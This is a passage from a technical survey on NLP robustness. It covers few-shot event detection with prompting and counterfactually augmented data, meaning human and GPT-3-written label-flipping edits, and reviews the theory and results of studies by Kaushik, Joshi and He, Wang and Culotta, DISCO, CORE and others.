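Plain fine-tuning matched the prototypical network on MAVEN, whereas Chen and colleagues had found it 13 points behind. Ma and colleagues suggest that MAVEN's 168 event types provide many examples in total, even if each type has few. They also found that existing prototype methods improved considerably with a better distance function and better scaling of the vectors. This fits the earlier observation that most of the causal adjustment's gain on MAVEN disappears when the comparison is learned.

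In a second setting, closer to that of Chen and colleagues, the models trained first on other event types from the same corpus. This usually helped on ACE05 and MAVEN, but it made most models worse on ERE, especially with two or five examples per type. So an encoder trained on familiar event types is not always a good starting point for new ones, whatever method is used to reduce word matching.

Wang, Yu and Huang (2022), in *The Art of Prompting*, come closest to a direct comparison because they use the same split of MAVEN into 120 familiar and 45 new event types. Their model reads a short description of an event type together with the sentence. They quote a score of 57.0 for the causal method. Their own model scored 63.4 when the description was just the name of the type, 65.1 with four typical triggers added, and 68.4 with a fuller description that also covered the participants. Part of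 the difference comes from their use of a larger version of BERT and ten examples per type instead of five.

A list of typical triggers helped even though it draws more attention to the words that the causal method is designed to play down. But for common words with many meanings, such as "get" and "give", descriptions that included a definition produced 7% to 10% fewer false predictions than lists of triggers.

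Later scores on MAVEN are higher still, but harder to interpret. Yue, Zeng and colleagues (2023) report 93.1 F1 with five examples per type in *Zero- and Few-Shot Event Detection via Prompt-Based Meta Learning*, compared with 60.6 for the strongest unmodified earlier method in their table. They use the same data split as Chen and colleagues but don't compare their results with the causal method. They note that existing methods rely heavily on triggers and do much worse when these are ambiguous. None of the three later studies tests whether averaging over substitute triggers still helps a stronger model.

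### Word lists in prompts

The usual way to detect events with a large language model is to prompt it directly. The standard prompt, as *DiCoRe* describes it, lists the event types and requests a list of event type and trigger pairs. Models used this way often overinterpret the context, which is a different mistake from the trigger curse.

Li and Deng (2025), in *Keyword-Centric Prompting for One-Shot Event Detection with Self-Generated Rationale Enhancements*, give the example of a model that marked "leaving" as the founding of an organisation in a text about a man leaving his job to become chairman of the London School of Economics. With two examples per event type, Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters found 61% of the events in ACE05, but only about one in twenty of its predictions was correct.

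Li and Deng first added a list of typical triggers to the prompt and pointed out any that occurred in the sentence. This removed most of the false alarms, but the model again relied on matching words. Given "form" as a typical trigger for founding an organisation, it marked "forming" as a trigger in a sentence about countries forming an antiwar bloc. In a second version, the model also proposed its own candidates, then judged whether each candidate fit the event's definition. It rejected "forming" because the sentence describes no new company or similar body.

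With one example per type, the F1 of DeepSeek-V3 on ACE05 rose from 34.0 with the plain prompt to 49.6 with the list and 57.6 with the judgements. In an experiment with Llama 2, removing the judging step lowered precision from 44.5% to 26.0% but raised recall from 45.7% to 53.5%. Like the causal adjustment, this step is meant to keep the word as evidence while making the decision depend on context too, but it needs no substitute words or causal graph. It doesn't always work, since all the versions marked "divorce" as the trigger of a Marry event.

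Results from 2026 depend strongly on the model and the form of the task. *Event Detection with a Context-Aware Encoder and LoRA for Improved Performance* (2026) reports that Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 36.1 micro-F1 on MAVEN without examples in the prompt and 64.0 with them. The model also output event types that were not on the list.

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Single- to Cross-Document*, gave newer models the easier task of choosing the real event triggers from three to six candidates in a sentence of Chinese news. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 85.5 F1, GPT-5.2-Pro 84.0 and DeepSeek-V3.2 81.7. Most of the wrong options look like triggers but are metaphors or refer to plans, hypothetical cases or events that did not happen, so a model cannot reject them by matching words alone. The models did not have to find the candidates or name the event type, so a model could recognise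 a real event and still confuse an attack with a dismissal.

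## Reviews and sentence pairs rewritten by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to change a text's label while changing as little else as possible. Replacing "fire" with another event trigger does the reverse, because it changes a word and keeps the label. If an editor turns a glowing review of a Spielberg film into a scathing review of the same film, Spielberg's name appears once with each label, so it doesn't help a classifier trained on both versions predict the label. Unlike backdoor adjustment, which needs a recorded confounder, this method doesn't require the editors to know which cues are spurious, because whatever they leave unchanged appears equally often with each label.

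### How the editing worked

For sentiment, the researchers excluded the longest fifth of IMDb film reviews to keep the work manageable, then sampled about 2,500, half of them positive. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to rewrite each review so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Many edits swapped one adjective for another. In subtler edits, workers put praise in scare quotes to make it sarcastic, raised a rating from 3 stars to 8, or turned a fact into a disappointed hope by writing that something was "supposed to be" fantastic.

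For NLI, they sampled 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI. Workers edited either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, so every original pair got four edited versions. In one pair, the premise places some students in a lecture hall, and the hypothesis says they are indoors. A worker changed the label from entailment to contradiction by rewriting the hypothesis to put the students on a soccer field. Three other workers checked each new label, and about 9% of the data failed the checks.

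| | Original texts, training | Edited texts, training | Original texts, test | Edited texts, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 1,707 | 1,707 | 488 | 488 |
| SNLI | 1,666 | 6,664 | 400 | 1,600 |

The study cost $10,778, at $0.65 per edit. In pilot runs workers needed about five minutes for a review and four for a sentence.

Two workers edited each review, and they mostly changed different words. Of the positions that either worker changed, both changed 26%. This share was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16% for the longest ones. So there is usually more than one way to flip a review's label, and a single editor changes only some of the words that matter. The final dataset contains one of the two versions, chosen at random.

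### Accuracy on original and edited texts

The table shows accuracy in percent for a support vector machine (SVM) that sees only which words a review contains, and for BERT.

| Training reviews | SVM, original test | SVM, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
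| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

An SVM trained on original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. It had given large weights to "horror" and "romantic", which editors had no reason to change, and these words stopped predicting sentiment once the training data included both versions of the reviews. On the original test, an SVM trained on the mixture scored less than two points below one trained on the same number of original reviews. BERT lost much less accuracy than the SVM on edited reviews, possibly because its pretraining had covered much other text.

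BERT had more trouble with edited sentence pairs.

| Training pairs | Original test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 6,700 edited | 64.7 | 64.6 | 67.8 |
| Both (8,300) | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Edited premises are difficult for a model that relies on the hypothesis alone, because the same hypothesis appears with different labels. Training on half a million ordinary pairs did not solve this problem, although it gave better results on edited hypotheses than training on the edited data. A simpler neural network that saw only hypotheses scored 60% on the original test after training on 8,300 original pairs, and 44% after training on the mixture of original and edited pairs. Always choosing the most common label gives 35%. The score dropped because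 three of the five versions of each pair share a hypothesis, and each of those three has a different label.

High accuracy on edited texts is nevertheless weak evidence of generalisation, because the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews, and their style is recognisable. BERT distinguished edited reviews from original ones with 77% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, although it had little success with sentence pairs. An SVM trained only on edited reviews scored 91% on edited reviews but 58% on original ones, which means much of what it learned applied only to edited text.

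Kaushik and colleagues also ran a better test, on texts that no editor had touched. They tried their sentiment classifiers on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets, and compared training on the mixture of original and edited reviews with training on the same number of original reviews. With the mixture, BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 4.1 on Yelp and 3.6 on Twitter. Across five kinds of model and three datasets, the mixture gave better results in 14 of 15 comparisons. But the comparison leaves out training on the 19,000 original reviews, which were already labeled and needed no editing. The study did not test its NLI classifiers on a different dataset.

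### Why editing should help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the gains with a linear toy model. A hidden confounder z influences two features, and only one of them affects the label:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

The u terms are independent random noise. In a film review, $x_1$ could stand for the opinions in the text and $x_2$ for the genre. A linear regression on both features gives $x_2$ a weight of zero, because $x_2$ adds no information about the label beyond what is already in $x_1$.

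This changes if $x_1$ is measured with error. Take a = b = c = 1, and let z, the noise terms and the measurement error all have a variance of 1. The regression then gives $x_1$ a weight of 0.6 and $x_2$ a weight of 0.2, because the genre helps make up for the error in measuring the opinions. Words on a page have no measurement error, but Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of them has much the same effect.

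Editing a text resembles setting $x_1$ from outside, once to fit each label. The confounder then no longer determines $x_1$, so the genre carries no information about the label and the classifier gives it no weight, however noisily $x_1$ is measured. The conclusion is the same if the label is assumed to cause the text, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review. The editor then simulates what the same reviewer would have written with the opposite opinion.

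In the toy model, a regression relies more on $x_2$ when $x_1$ is noisier and less on $x_2$ when $x_2$ itself is noisier. If the words that editors change correspond to $x_1$, then replacing them with random words in the training data should badly hurt transfer, while replacing the other words should do less harm or even help. On Yelp, the accuracy of an SVM trained on original reviews fell from 79.9% to about 51% when random words replaced all the edited words, but rose by 1.5 points when they replaced all the other words. BERT lost 31 points in the first case and 14 in the second. The pattern did not appear when a neural network's attention scores were used to pick the words.

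So the editors change words that matter, but they may not change all of them. BERT's loss of 14 points suggests that the unedited words also contain useful evidence, although random words generally make a text harder to read too.

### Edited pairs against new pairs

For NLI, the benefit disappeared when models were tested on another dataset. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, on random samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone, then tested it on MNLI. Median accuracy was no higher with the edited pairs than with the ordinary pairs, though both were better than the originals alone.

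Huang and colleagues point to a lack of variety in the edited data. An edited sentence repeats most of the original, and the edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in ordinary samples of the same size. The model trained on edited pairs also did worse than both of the others on a test that adds the words "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. These words introduce a negation without changing the correct label.

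If an edited example is worth no more than a new one, the case for editing depends on its price. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, studied this with BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about short passages. Starting from 4,000 questions, workers changed up to four words at a time, usually to flip the answer, and produced a set of 17,000. Let r be the cost of an edited question relative to a new one. A budget of b new questions then buys C groups, each with one new question and c − 1 edited versions of it, where

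$$b = \big(1 + (c-1)\,r\big)\,C$$

A budget of 1,500 buys 375 groups of four, or 1,500 questions, when r = 1, and about 2,140 questions when r = 0.6.

When edited and new questions cost the same, they produced about equally good models. When an edited question cost 0.6 times as much as a new one (r = 0.6), the model trained on groups was 9% more robust on expert-edited questions and 4.5% better on MultiRC, a different question-answering dataset. The MultiRC gain amounts to about 12 more correct answers out of 260. Khashabi and colleagues paid $0.20 per edited question and assumed that a new one would cost around $0.60, which would make r about 0.33, but they did not know what BoolQ's makers had paid.

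Editing may not save time in NLI. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to write hypotheses either in empty boxes or by editing text already in the boxes. Either way, three hypotheses for a premise took three to four minutes. These annotators were not flipping the labels of finished examples, but the workers in the pilot by Kaushik and colleagues needed about four minutes for a single edited sentence, which also gives no reason to think that editing is faster. Editing did have one advantage for Bowman and colleagues, because starting from a copy of the premise largely removed the link between negation and contradiction. But models trained first on this data did no better on eight other language tasks than models trained first on hypotheses written in empty boxes.

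### Edits that change only part of the evidence

Joshi and He (2021) explain why theory and results disagree in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. For example, if a premise says that a lady's two children are eating pizza, a worker can make the hypothesis "the two children are eating" false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, as a spurious cue would, and the model learns to ignore it.

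Their linear model makes this precise. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust features $x_r$ always relate to the label in the same way, while the relation between the label and the spurious features $x_s$ can change after training. In the training data,

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\, I)$$

so each feature varies around a mean that changes sign with the label. Let both mean vectors have length 1, which makes the two groups equally informative. Least-squares regression on unedited data then gives the weights $(\mu_r/3,\ \mu_s/3)$ and relies on both groups equally. The best classifier that ignores the spurious features has the weights $(\mu_r/2,\ 0)$.

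A complete edit adds $-2y\mu_r$ to the robust features, which moves them from values typical of the old label to values typical of the new one, and leaves $x_s$ unchanged. When the originals and edits are combined, each value of $x_s$ occurs once with each label, so its correlation with the label is zero. Regression on the combined data gives exactly $(\mu_r/2,\ 0)$, without anyone having to identify the spurious features.

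Now split the robust features into $x_{r1}$, which the editors change, and $x_{r2}$, which they don't. The regression can't distinguish $x_{r2}$ from $x_s$, because both keep their values when the label flips, and it gives both a weight of zero. The weights become

$$\left(\frac{\mu_{r1}}{1+a},\ 0,\ 0\right), \qquad a = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$$

where a is the share of the robust evidence that the edits cover.

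Joshi and He measure error as the average squared difference between a classifier's score and the score of the robust classifier, on test data where $x_s$ is pure noise. Without edits, the error is 1/6. Their proposition states that partial edits do worse than this if a is below about 0.767. The number comes from a slip in the proof, which treats $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$ as uncorrelated. Both depend on the label, so they correlate with each other. With this correlation included, the error after partial edits is

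$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

which exceeds 1/6 when a is below 1/2. The qualitative claim survives, but edits need to cover only half of the robust evidence to be better than nothing, not three quarters.

The same model also gives classification accuracy, which depends on what happens to the spurious features after training.

| Training data | Correlation persists | Correlation vanishes | Correlation reverses |
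|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Complete edits | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Partial edits, a = 0.7 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Partial edits, a = 0.3 | 71% | 71% | 71% |

The proposition concerns the middle column, where the accuracies also cross at a = 1/2. Edits raise accuracy if the correlation reverses, even when they are poor, and lower it if the correlation persists, even when they are perfect. Backdoor adjustment has the same trade-off, but with edits, accuracy also suffers from whatever the editors left out.

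### Training on one kind of edit, testing on another

To look for this effect in real data, Joshi and He used linguistic rules to sort the edits by type, such as replacing single words, replacing phrases, inserting or deleting words, and changing a negation or a quantity. For each of the three most common types in SNLI, they trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and their 700 edited versions. They trained the comparison model on 1,400 unedited pairs. The table's columns give accuracy on each type of edit.

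| Training data | Word | Insertion | Phrase | Quantity | Negation | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but gave 55.0% on negation edits, compared with 69.3% for training on unedited data. The edited data did worse than the unedited data in 11 of the 15 cases where the training and test edits were of different types. Training on phrase replacements transferred best, probably because that category is broad and includes many of the changes in the others.

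The 14-point gap on the negation test is the most striking result but also the least certain. The test has only 80 examples, so the gap amounts to about 11 answers. The gap was 9 points with other random samples of the training data. It disappeared when Joshi and He trained on 7,000 pairs, only a tenth of which were edits, with both models scoring 77.3%.

The results on BoolQ were also much milder. Edits made up about 7% of the 9,427 training questions, and they improved accuracy in 10 of the 12 cases where the training and test edits were of different types. A model trained on word replacements scored 70.8% on changed quantities, compared with 61.0% without edits. Partial edits therefore seem to do most harm when they dominate a small training set, because many ordinary examples keep the model using the other robust features.

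### Variety, quantity and stronger biases

If missing variety is the problem, adding more types of edit should help even if the number of examples stays the same. Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs and started with insertions only. As they added other types one at a time, accuracy on MNLI rose.

Collecting more edits of the usual kind did not have the same effect. Edited SNLI data gave better accuracy on MNLI than unedited data below about 2,000 examples, but beyond that its curve flattened and unedited data overtook it. On BoolQ, edited and unedited data performed about equally at 1,000 examples, and adding more edited questions made results on MultiRC worse. Joshi and He suspect that new edits mostly repeat the types already present, whereas each new unedited example can add a robust feature that no editor thought of changing.

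Better pretraining also reduced the benefit of edited data. On MNLI, BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without it. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edited data and 73.8% without it.

The edits also strengthened two of the trigger cues they were supposed to weaken. Among hypotheses with a negation word, the share labelled "contradiction" was higher in the edited data than in the original pairs. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction, training on edited data gave 55.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for unedited data. On the test that adds "and false is not true", edited data gave 49.6% and unedited data 57.5%. These results confirm an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues.

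Yet the same dataset made hypotheses less informative overall. Both results are possible because the premise edits balance only the words of the original hypothesis, which appears once with each label. The workers also rewrote hypotheses, and any new link between negation and contradiction must come from those rewrites.

The second cue is word overlap. Among pairs in which the premise contains more than 90% of the hypothesis's words, entailment was more common in the edited data than in the originals. It is less clear that this made models worse, because models trained with and without the edited data all scored below 10% on the part of HANS where high overlap does not imply entailment. Any difference between them had to be small.

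### Getting more from the same edits

Later work kept the edited texts and changed the training objective. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call the problem of incomplete edits "myopia" and add two penalties to the usual loss. The first treats originals and edits as two environments and penalises a classifier whose output would need different rescaling in each. The second penalises differences between the network's internal representations of an original and its edit, but only in the part that has no influence on the prediction, which they assume holds the spurious features.

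With human edits, the penalties raised average accuracy on other datasets by 1.4 to 3.7 points for sentiment and by 1.2 to 1.7 points for NLI. Fan and colleagues also found that a RoBERTa model trained on edited reviews without the penalties tended to misclassify sentences with a complicated structure. For example, one review calls a film predictable but then praises its style. The model trained on original reviews classified it as positive with 99% confidence, while the one trained on edits classified it as negative by a small margin. This fits the theory, since minimal edits change words such as "predictable" far more often than they change constructions with "but".

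Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PairCFR*, use contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of texts with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}}$$

Each training batch contains a text, its edited versions and unrelated texts. The model needs only the edited words to tell a text from its edited versions, but it can use many more features to tell the text from unrelated ones with another label. Including the unrelated texts is supposed to keep the model using evidence from the unedited words too.

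Qiu and colleagues gave each method the same amount of training data, so their comparison separates the value of editing from that of extra examples. The table shows accuracy averaged over four other sentiment datasets and five other NLI test sets. "Contrastive, no edits" uses paraphrases made by translating a text into another language and back.

| Training | BERT, sentiment | BERT, NLI | RoBERTa, sentiment | RoBERTa, NLI |
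|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no edits | 85.4 | 52.4 | 87.1 | 64.7 |
| Contrastive, no edits | 85.8 | 52.4 | 89.3 | 65.9 |
| Plain, with edits | 86.3 | 52.7 | 87.7 | 63.8 |
| Penalties of Fan and colleagues | 86.3 | 54.8 | 89.0 | 64.7 |
| PairCFR | 87.7 | 55.6 | 89.9 | 66.8 |

Without a special objective, training on human edits improved sentiment results by about a point and gave no reliable gain on NLI. PairCFR did best in every column, but for RoBERTa, contrastive learning on paraphrases came within a point of it on both tasks, so most of PairCFR's advantage over plain training can be had without any edits. The edits contributed more for BERT on NLI, where contrastive learning without them gained nothing over plain training.

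The comparison also helps with the two biases. Plain training on edited pairs lowered accuracy on the negation test by 6 to 10 points for BERT, RoBERTa and a third model, in line with the two earlier studies. The same models improved by 3 to 7 points on a test of word overlap, so the stronger overlap cue in the data did not make them worse, at least on this test.

Variety mattered here as well. T5, another pretrained model, averaged 58.6% on the NLI test sets when trained with PairCFR on one edit per original. With all four edits it averaged 64.5%, although the training set also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs. The same model averaged 61.2% after contrastive training on 20,000 original pairs. Nearly all of the smaller edited set's advantage over the original pairs comes from the word-overlap test, where T5 scored 67.1% with the edited set and 52.9% with the original pairs. On the two halves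 of MNLI, the edited set was ahead by only 1.5 and 0.2 points.

The studies don't fully agree on whether plain edited data improves transfer from SNLI to MNLI. Fan and colleagues report that BERT and RoBERTa did better with edits than with the same amount of original data. Huang, Joshi, Qiu and their colleagues all found either no gain or a loss for RoBERTa. The case for edited data is stronger in sentiment classification. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because a review has fewer kinds of evidence, so an editor can cover most of them, whereas almost any word in a sentence pair can decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

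Researchers still train on the 2019 edits. *SALAD* (2025), for instance, combines them with contrastive learning and text from a large language model. Researchers also use human edits as test data. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), annotators edited English texts by hand to test classifiers trained on machine-written edits. Classifiers can less easily pass such a test by learning the editors' habits, because the training and test edits come from different sources.

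## Counterfactual examples written by machines

Human edits are slow to collect and cover only part of the evidence for a label. A program can write thousands of edits quickly, but it has to find the words that determine the label and replace them so that the label changes. Early work focused mostly on finding the words. Language models made replacing them much easier, and checking the results became the main difficulty.

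### Finding the words that carry the label

Wang and Culotta worked on finding the words in the study that supplied the Spielberg example. For each sentence s that contains a word w, their method looks for the sentence s* in the dataset that has the most similar context but doesn't contain w. It then averages the difference between the two labels, which are 1 or −1, over all N sentences with the word:

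$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s \ni w} (y_s - y_{s^*})$$

In causal inference, this average is an estimate of a treatment effect, where the treatment is the use of the word. For "refreshing", one positive sentence begins "it's refreshing to see a movie that", and its closest match is a negative sentence that begins "it's rare to see a movie that". This pair contributes 2 to the sum. A sentence about Spielberg's direction matches one about the direction of someone called Kevin. Both are positive, so this pair contributes 0.

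The estimate depends on good matches, and a dataset of 10,000 sentences often has none for a given context. Wang and Culotta therefore combined the estimate with other measures, such as the similarity of the closest matches, to train a second classifier that separates spurious from genuine words. This needed fewer than 300 hand-labelled words per dataset. Given one word of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 66% to 82% of the time, and 70% to 74% of the time on a dataset it had not trained on.

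They used the result to delete suspect words from the sentiment and toxicity classifiers. On film reviews, this raised the score by up to 20 points for sentences where a cue misleads the classifier, but lowered it by about 20 points for sentences where the cue helps.

### Swapping antonyms

In a follow-up, *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020), Wang and Culotta used the matches to write new training examples:

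1. Train a logistic regression and take the words with large weights.
2. For each word, find the closest match with the opposite label. Treat the word as genuine if the similarity of the two contexts is above 0.95.
3. Look up antonyms, and keep those whose weight has the opposite sign.
4. In each training text, replace every genuine word with an antonym, flip the label, and add the result to the training data.

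For example, the negative sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me" becomes positive when "interesting" replaces "boring". In a classifier for Kindle book reviews, "free" had a weight of −1.41 because it often appeared in negative reviews. After augmentation, its weight was −0.92. The threshold of 0.95 is strict, so the method found only 32 genuine words for film reviews, and human annotators agreed with 27 of them.

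The table gives accuracy in percent on original texts and on versions that people had edited to flip the label.

| Training data | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, edited | Film sentences, original | Film sentences, edited | Kindle, original | Kindle, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 81.6 | 61.5 | 71.1 | 60.5 | 88.8 | 51.4 |
| With swaps, words found automatically | 74.2 | 74.4 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 86.6 | 62.4 |
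| With swaps, words listed by people | 77.3 | 85.7 | 68.5 | 72.6 | 75.2 | 72.0 |
| With human edits | 81.8 | 86.9 | 70.5 | 76.2 | – | – |

Without augmentation, accuracy was 11 to 37 points lower on edited texts than on original ones. Antonym swaps raised accuracy on the edited texts by 12 to 24 points when people had listed the genuine words, fewer than 300 per dataset, but by only 6 to 13 points when the method was fully automatic. Listing the words still takes less work than editing a thousand reviews, and most of the benefit came from the first 100 words.

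The swaps lowered accuracy on original texts, by almost 14 points for Kindle reviews with the human word list. With a neural network instead of logistic regression, the automatic swaps raised accuracy on edited film reviews by 4 points and lowered it on original ones by 12. Wang and Culotta didn't test any classifier on a dataset it wasn't trained on.

### Several substitutes and groups of words

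A single replacement is weak evidence that a word is genuine, because the classifier may mislabel the new sentence. *C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) therefore tests four replacements for each word. It ranks the words of a text by how strongly each affects the classifier's loss, partly masks the top word, and uses BERT to generate the replacements. If the classifier assigns two of the four new sentences to each class, the word counts as genuine. Otherwise, the method moves on to the next word. In "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", "celebrity" ranks first, but the method rejects it and selects "not".

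The method makes two copies of the text, one with the genuine word masked and one with some other word masked. A contrastive penalty then moves the original's representation away from the first copy's and towards the second's. The method never writes a text with the opposite label, and the penalty doesn't use labels, so no copy can carry a wrong label.

Choi and colleagues trained on one of three sentiment datasets and tested on the other two. Averaged over the six combinations, plain BERT scored 83.6% and C2L scored 85.5%. Using C2L's penalty with ordinary texts from the same or the opposite class gave 83.8%, and masking the top-ranked word without checking it gave 83.5%. So nearly all of the gain depended on picking the right word to mask. On human-edited sentence pairs, C2L's gain of about 2 points was within the variation between training runs.

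Changing one word is often not enough to reverse a text's label. Replacing "interesting" with "boring" in "an interesting and important film" gives "a boring and important film", which is not clearly negative. *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search* (Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that looks for groups of words that jointly affect the prediction. The program replaces single words with antonyms, or masks them if they have none, and keeps the two replacements that change the prediction most. It then tries adding a second word to each, and a third. In the example, it finds "interesting" and "important" and writes "a boring and unimportant film". Training uses a contrastive penalty similar to that of C2L, with the three most influential groups as negative examples.

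Song and colleagues compared the three methods on eight review datasets and four toxicity datasets, grouped into sets of four. The table shows accuracy averaged over all 36 cases in which a model was trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same set.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 78.6 | 79.1 |
| Antonym swaps | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| C2L | 80.6 | 82.9 |
| Word groups | 82.5 | 84.5 |

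All three methods scored higher than plain training when tested on data from other sources, which is better evidence than a test on edited texts. But the word-group method's lead is probably overstated, because Song and colleagues chose its penalty strength and number of groups by comparing results on the target datasets. The gains behind the averages also varied widely. BERT trained on DVD reviews scored 63% on electronics reviews with plain training and 77% with word groups, while many other gains were only a point or two.

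### Using real sentences as a guide

Replacing words with antonyms limits the edits to what a dictionary contains. A language model can rewrite a text freely, but it tends to repeat certain edits. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) try to vary the edits by giving the model words from real sentences. They first train a search model on pairs of texts with opposite labels, such as the human-edited reviews of Kaushik and colleagues. The search model then takes a text and finds sentences that resemble it but suggest the opposite label. For film reviews, it searches about 8 million sentences from other reviews.

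The sentences it finds are usually about something else, so they can't serve as edits themselves. Dixit and colleagues extract keywords from them and prompt GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, with the keywords, the original text, four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers.

In one MNLI example, the premise gives someone's taxes as a hundred and thirty-five, and the hypothesis is "My taxes are $135". Without retrieved keywords, GPT-3 made the hypothesis false by writing "My taxes are not $135". The search model then found a sentence about a sister who had spent over $2,000 on a computer she'd probably never use. Using keywords from that sentence, GPT-3 wrote "My taxes are probably over $135". The second edit is less predictable, but "probably" also makes the contradiction less certain.

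The same pattern appears in the full set of about 9,500 edits, where GPT-3 used negation in 1,400 without retrieval and in 691 with it. Without retrieval, GPT-3 repeats the overuse of negation that made "not" a trigger cue. Training on the edits made without retrieval also lowered the score on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. A model trained on MNLI alone scored 68.2%, compared with 64.4% after training on MNLI plus those edits and 72.6% after training on MNLI plus the edits made with retrieval.

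Retrieval also made human edits more varied. Dixit and colleagues found that editors who saw the retrieved sentences kept less of the original wording than editors who saw only the text.

### Writing too many edits and filtering them

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *DISCO*, generate far more edits than they need and discard most of the doubtful ones. They work on SNLI and change only the premise:

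1. Split the premise into phrases with a grammatical parser.
2. Replace one phrase with a blank, and prompt GPT-3 to fill it so that the hypothesis becomes true, false or merely possible. Repeat this for every phrase, since nobody knows in advance which one can flip the label.
3. Discard results that copy the prompt, repeat the other sentence, share too many words with it or use negation as an easy way out.
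4. Run a strong NLI model, the teacher, on the pair before and after the edit, and keep the edit if the new label has become much more probable.

For a premise P, a hypothesis H and a new label l′, with P′ as the edited premise, the last step computes

$$\Delta = p(l' \mid P', H) - p(l' \mid P, H)$$

If the teacher gives "entailment" a probability of 5% before the edit and 90% after it, Δ is 0.85. If an edit flips the label but the teacher fails to recognise the change, the edit gets a low score and the filter discards it. The negation rule in the third step is also limited, since it only catches patterns that somebody has already noticed.

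The surviving edits were more varied than human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much wording a set of texts shares, they scored 0.23, compared with 0.79 for the edits crowd workers wrote for Kaushik and colleagues. This suggests that the machine edits rely less on a few stock changes, but it doesn't prove that they cover more of the evidence for a label.

Other researchers use simpler prompts. *SALAD* first works out which parts of speech affect the label most, then tells the language model which words to change. For NLI, it only turns entailment into contradiction and vice versa, leaving out the neutral class.

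### How many edits keep the old label?

In several studies, people labeled a sample of the edits. "Wrong" in the table means the edited text did not have the intended label.

| Edits | Check before use | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, sexist posts | None | 14% |
| ChatGPT, hate speech | None | 42% |
| GPT-3 with retrieval, film reviews | None | 41% |
| GPT-3 with retrieval, MNLI | None | 40% |
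| GPT-3, SNLI | Rules and a teacher model | 17% |
| People, SNLI | Other crowd workers | 17% |

The figures for unchecked edits come from samples of about 100, so they could easily be off by 10 points. The last two rows come from the study by Chen and colleagues, whose annotators judged both sets the same way. Other workers had already approved the human edits, so much of the 17% must reflect disagreement about what counts as entailment. Filtering brought the machine's error rate down to the human rate. But GPT-3 was worse than people at writing contradictions, which people often produced with a simple negation.

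An edit that fails to change a text's true label can still weaken a spurious cue. Suppose 100 positive reviews contain both "wonderful" and "Spielberg". Each gets an edited copy labelled negative, but 40 of the copies still contain "wonderful". "Spielberg" now appears 100 times with each label, as it would if every edit had worked. "Wonderful" appears in 140 texts, 100 of them labelled positive, so it predicts the label 71% of the time instead of always. Failed edits therefore make the genuine cue less reliable without restoring the spurious one. This may be why Dixit and colleagues' edits improved classifiers even though about 40% had the wrong label.

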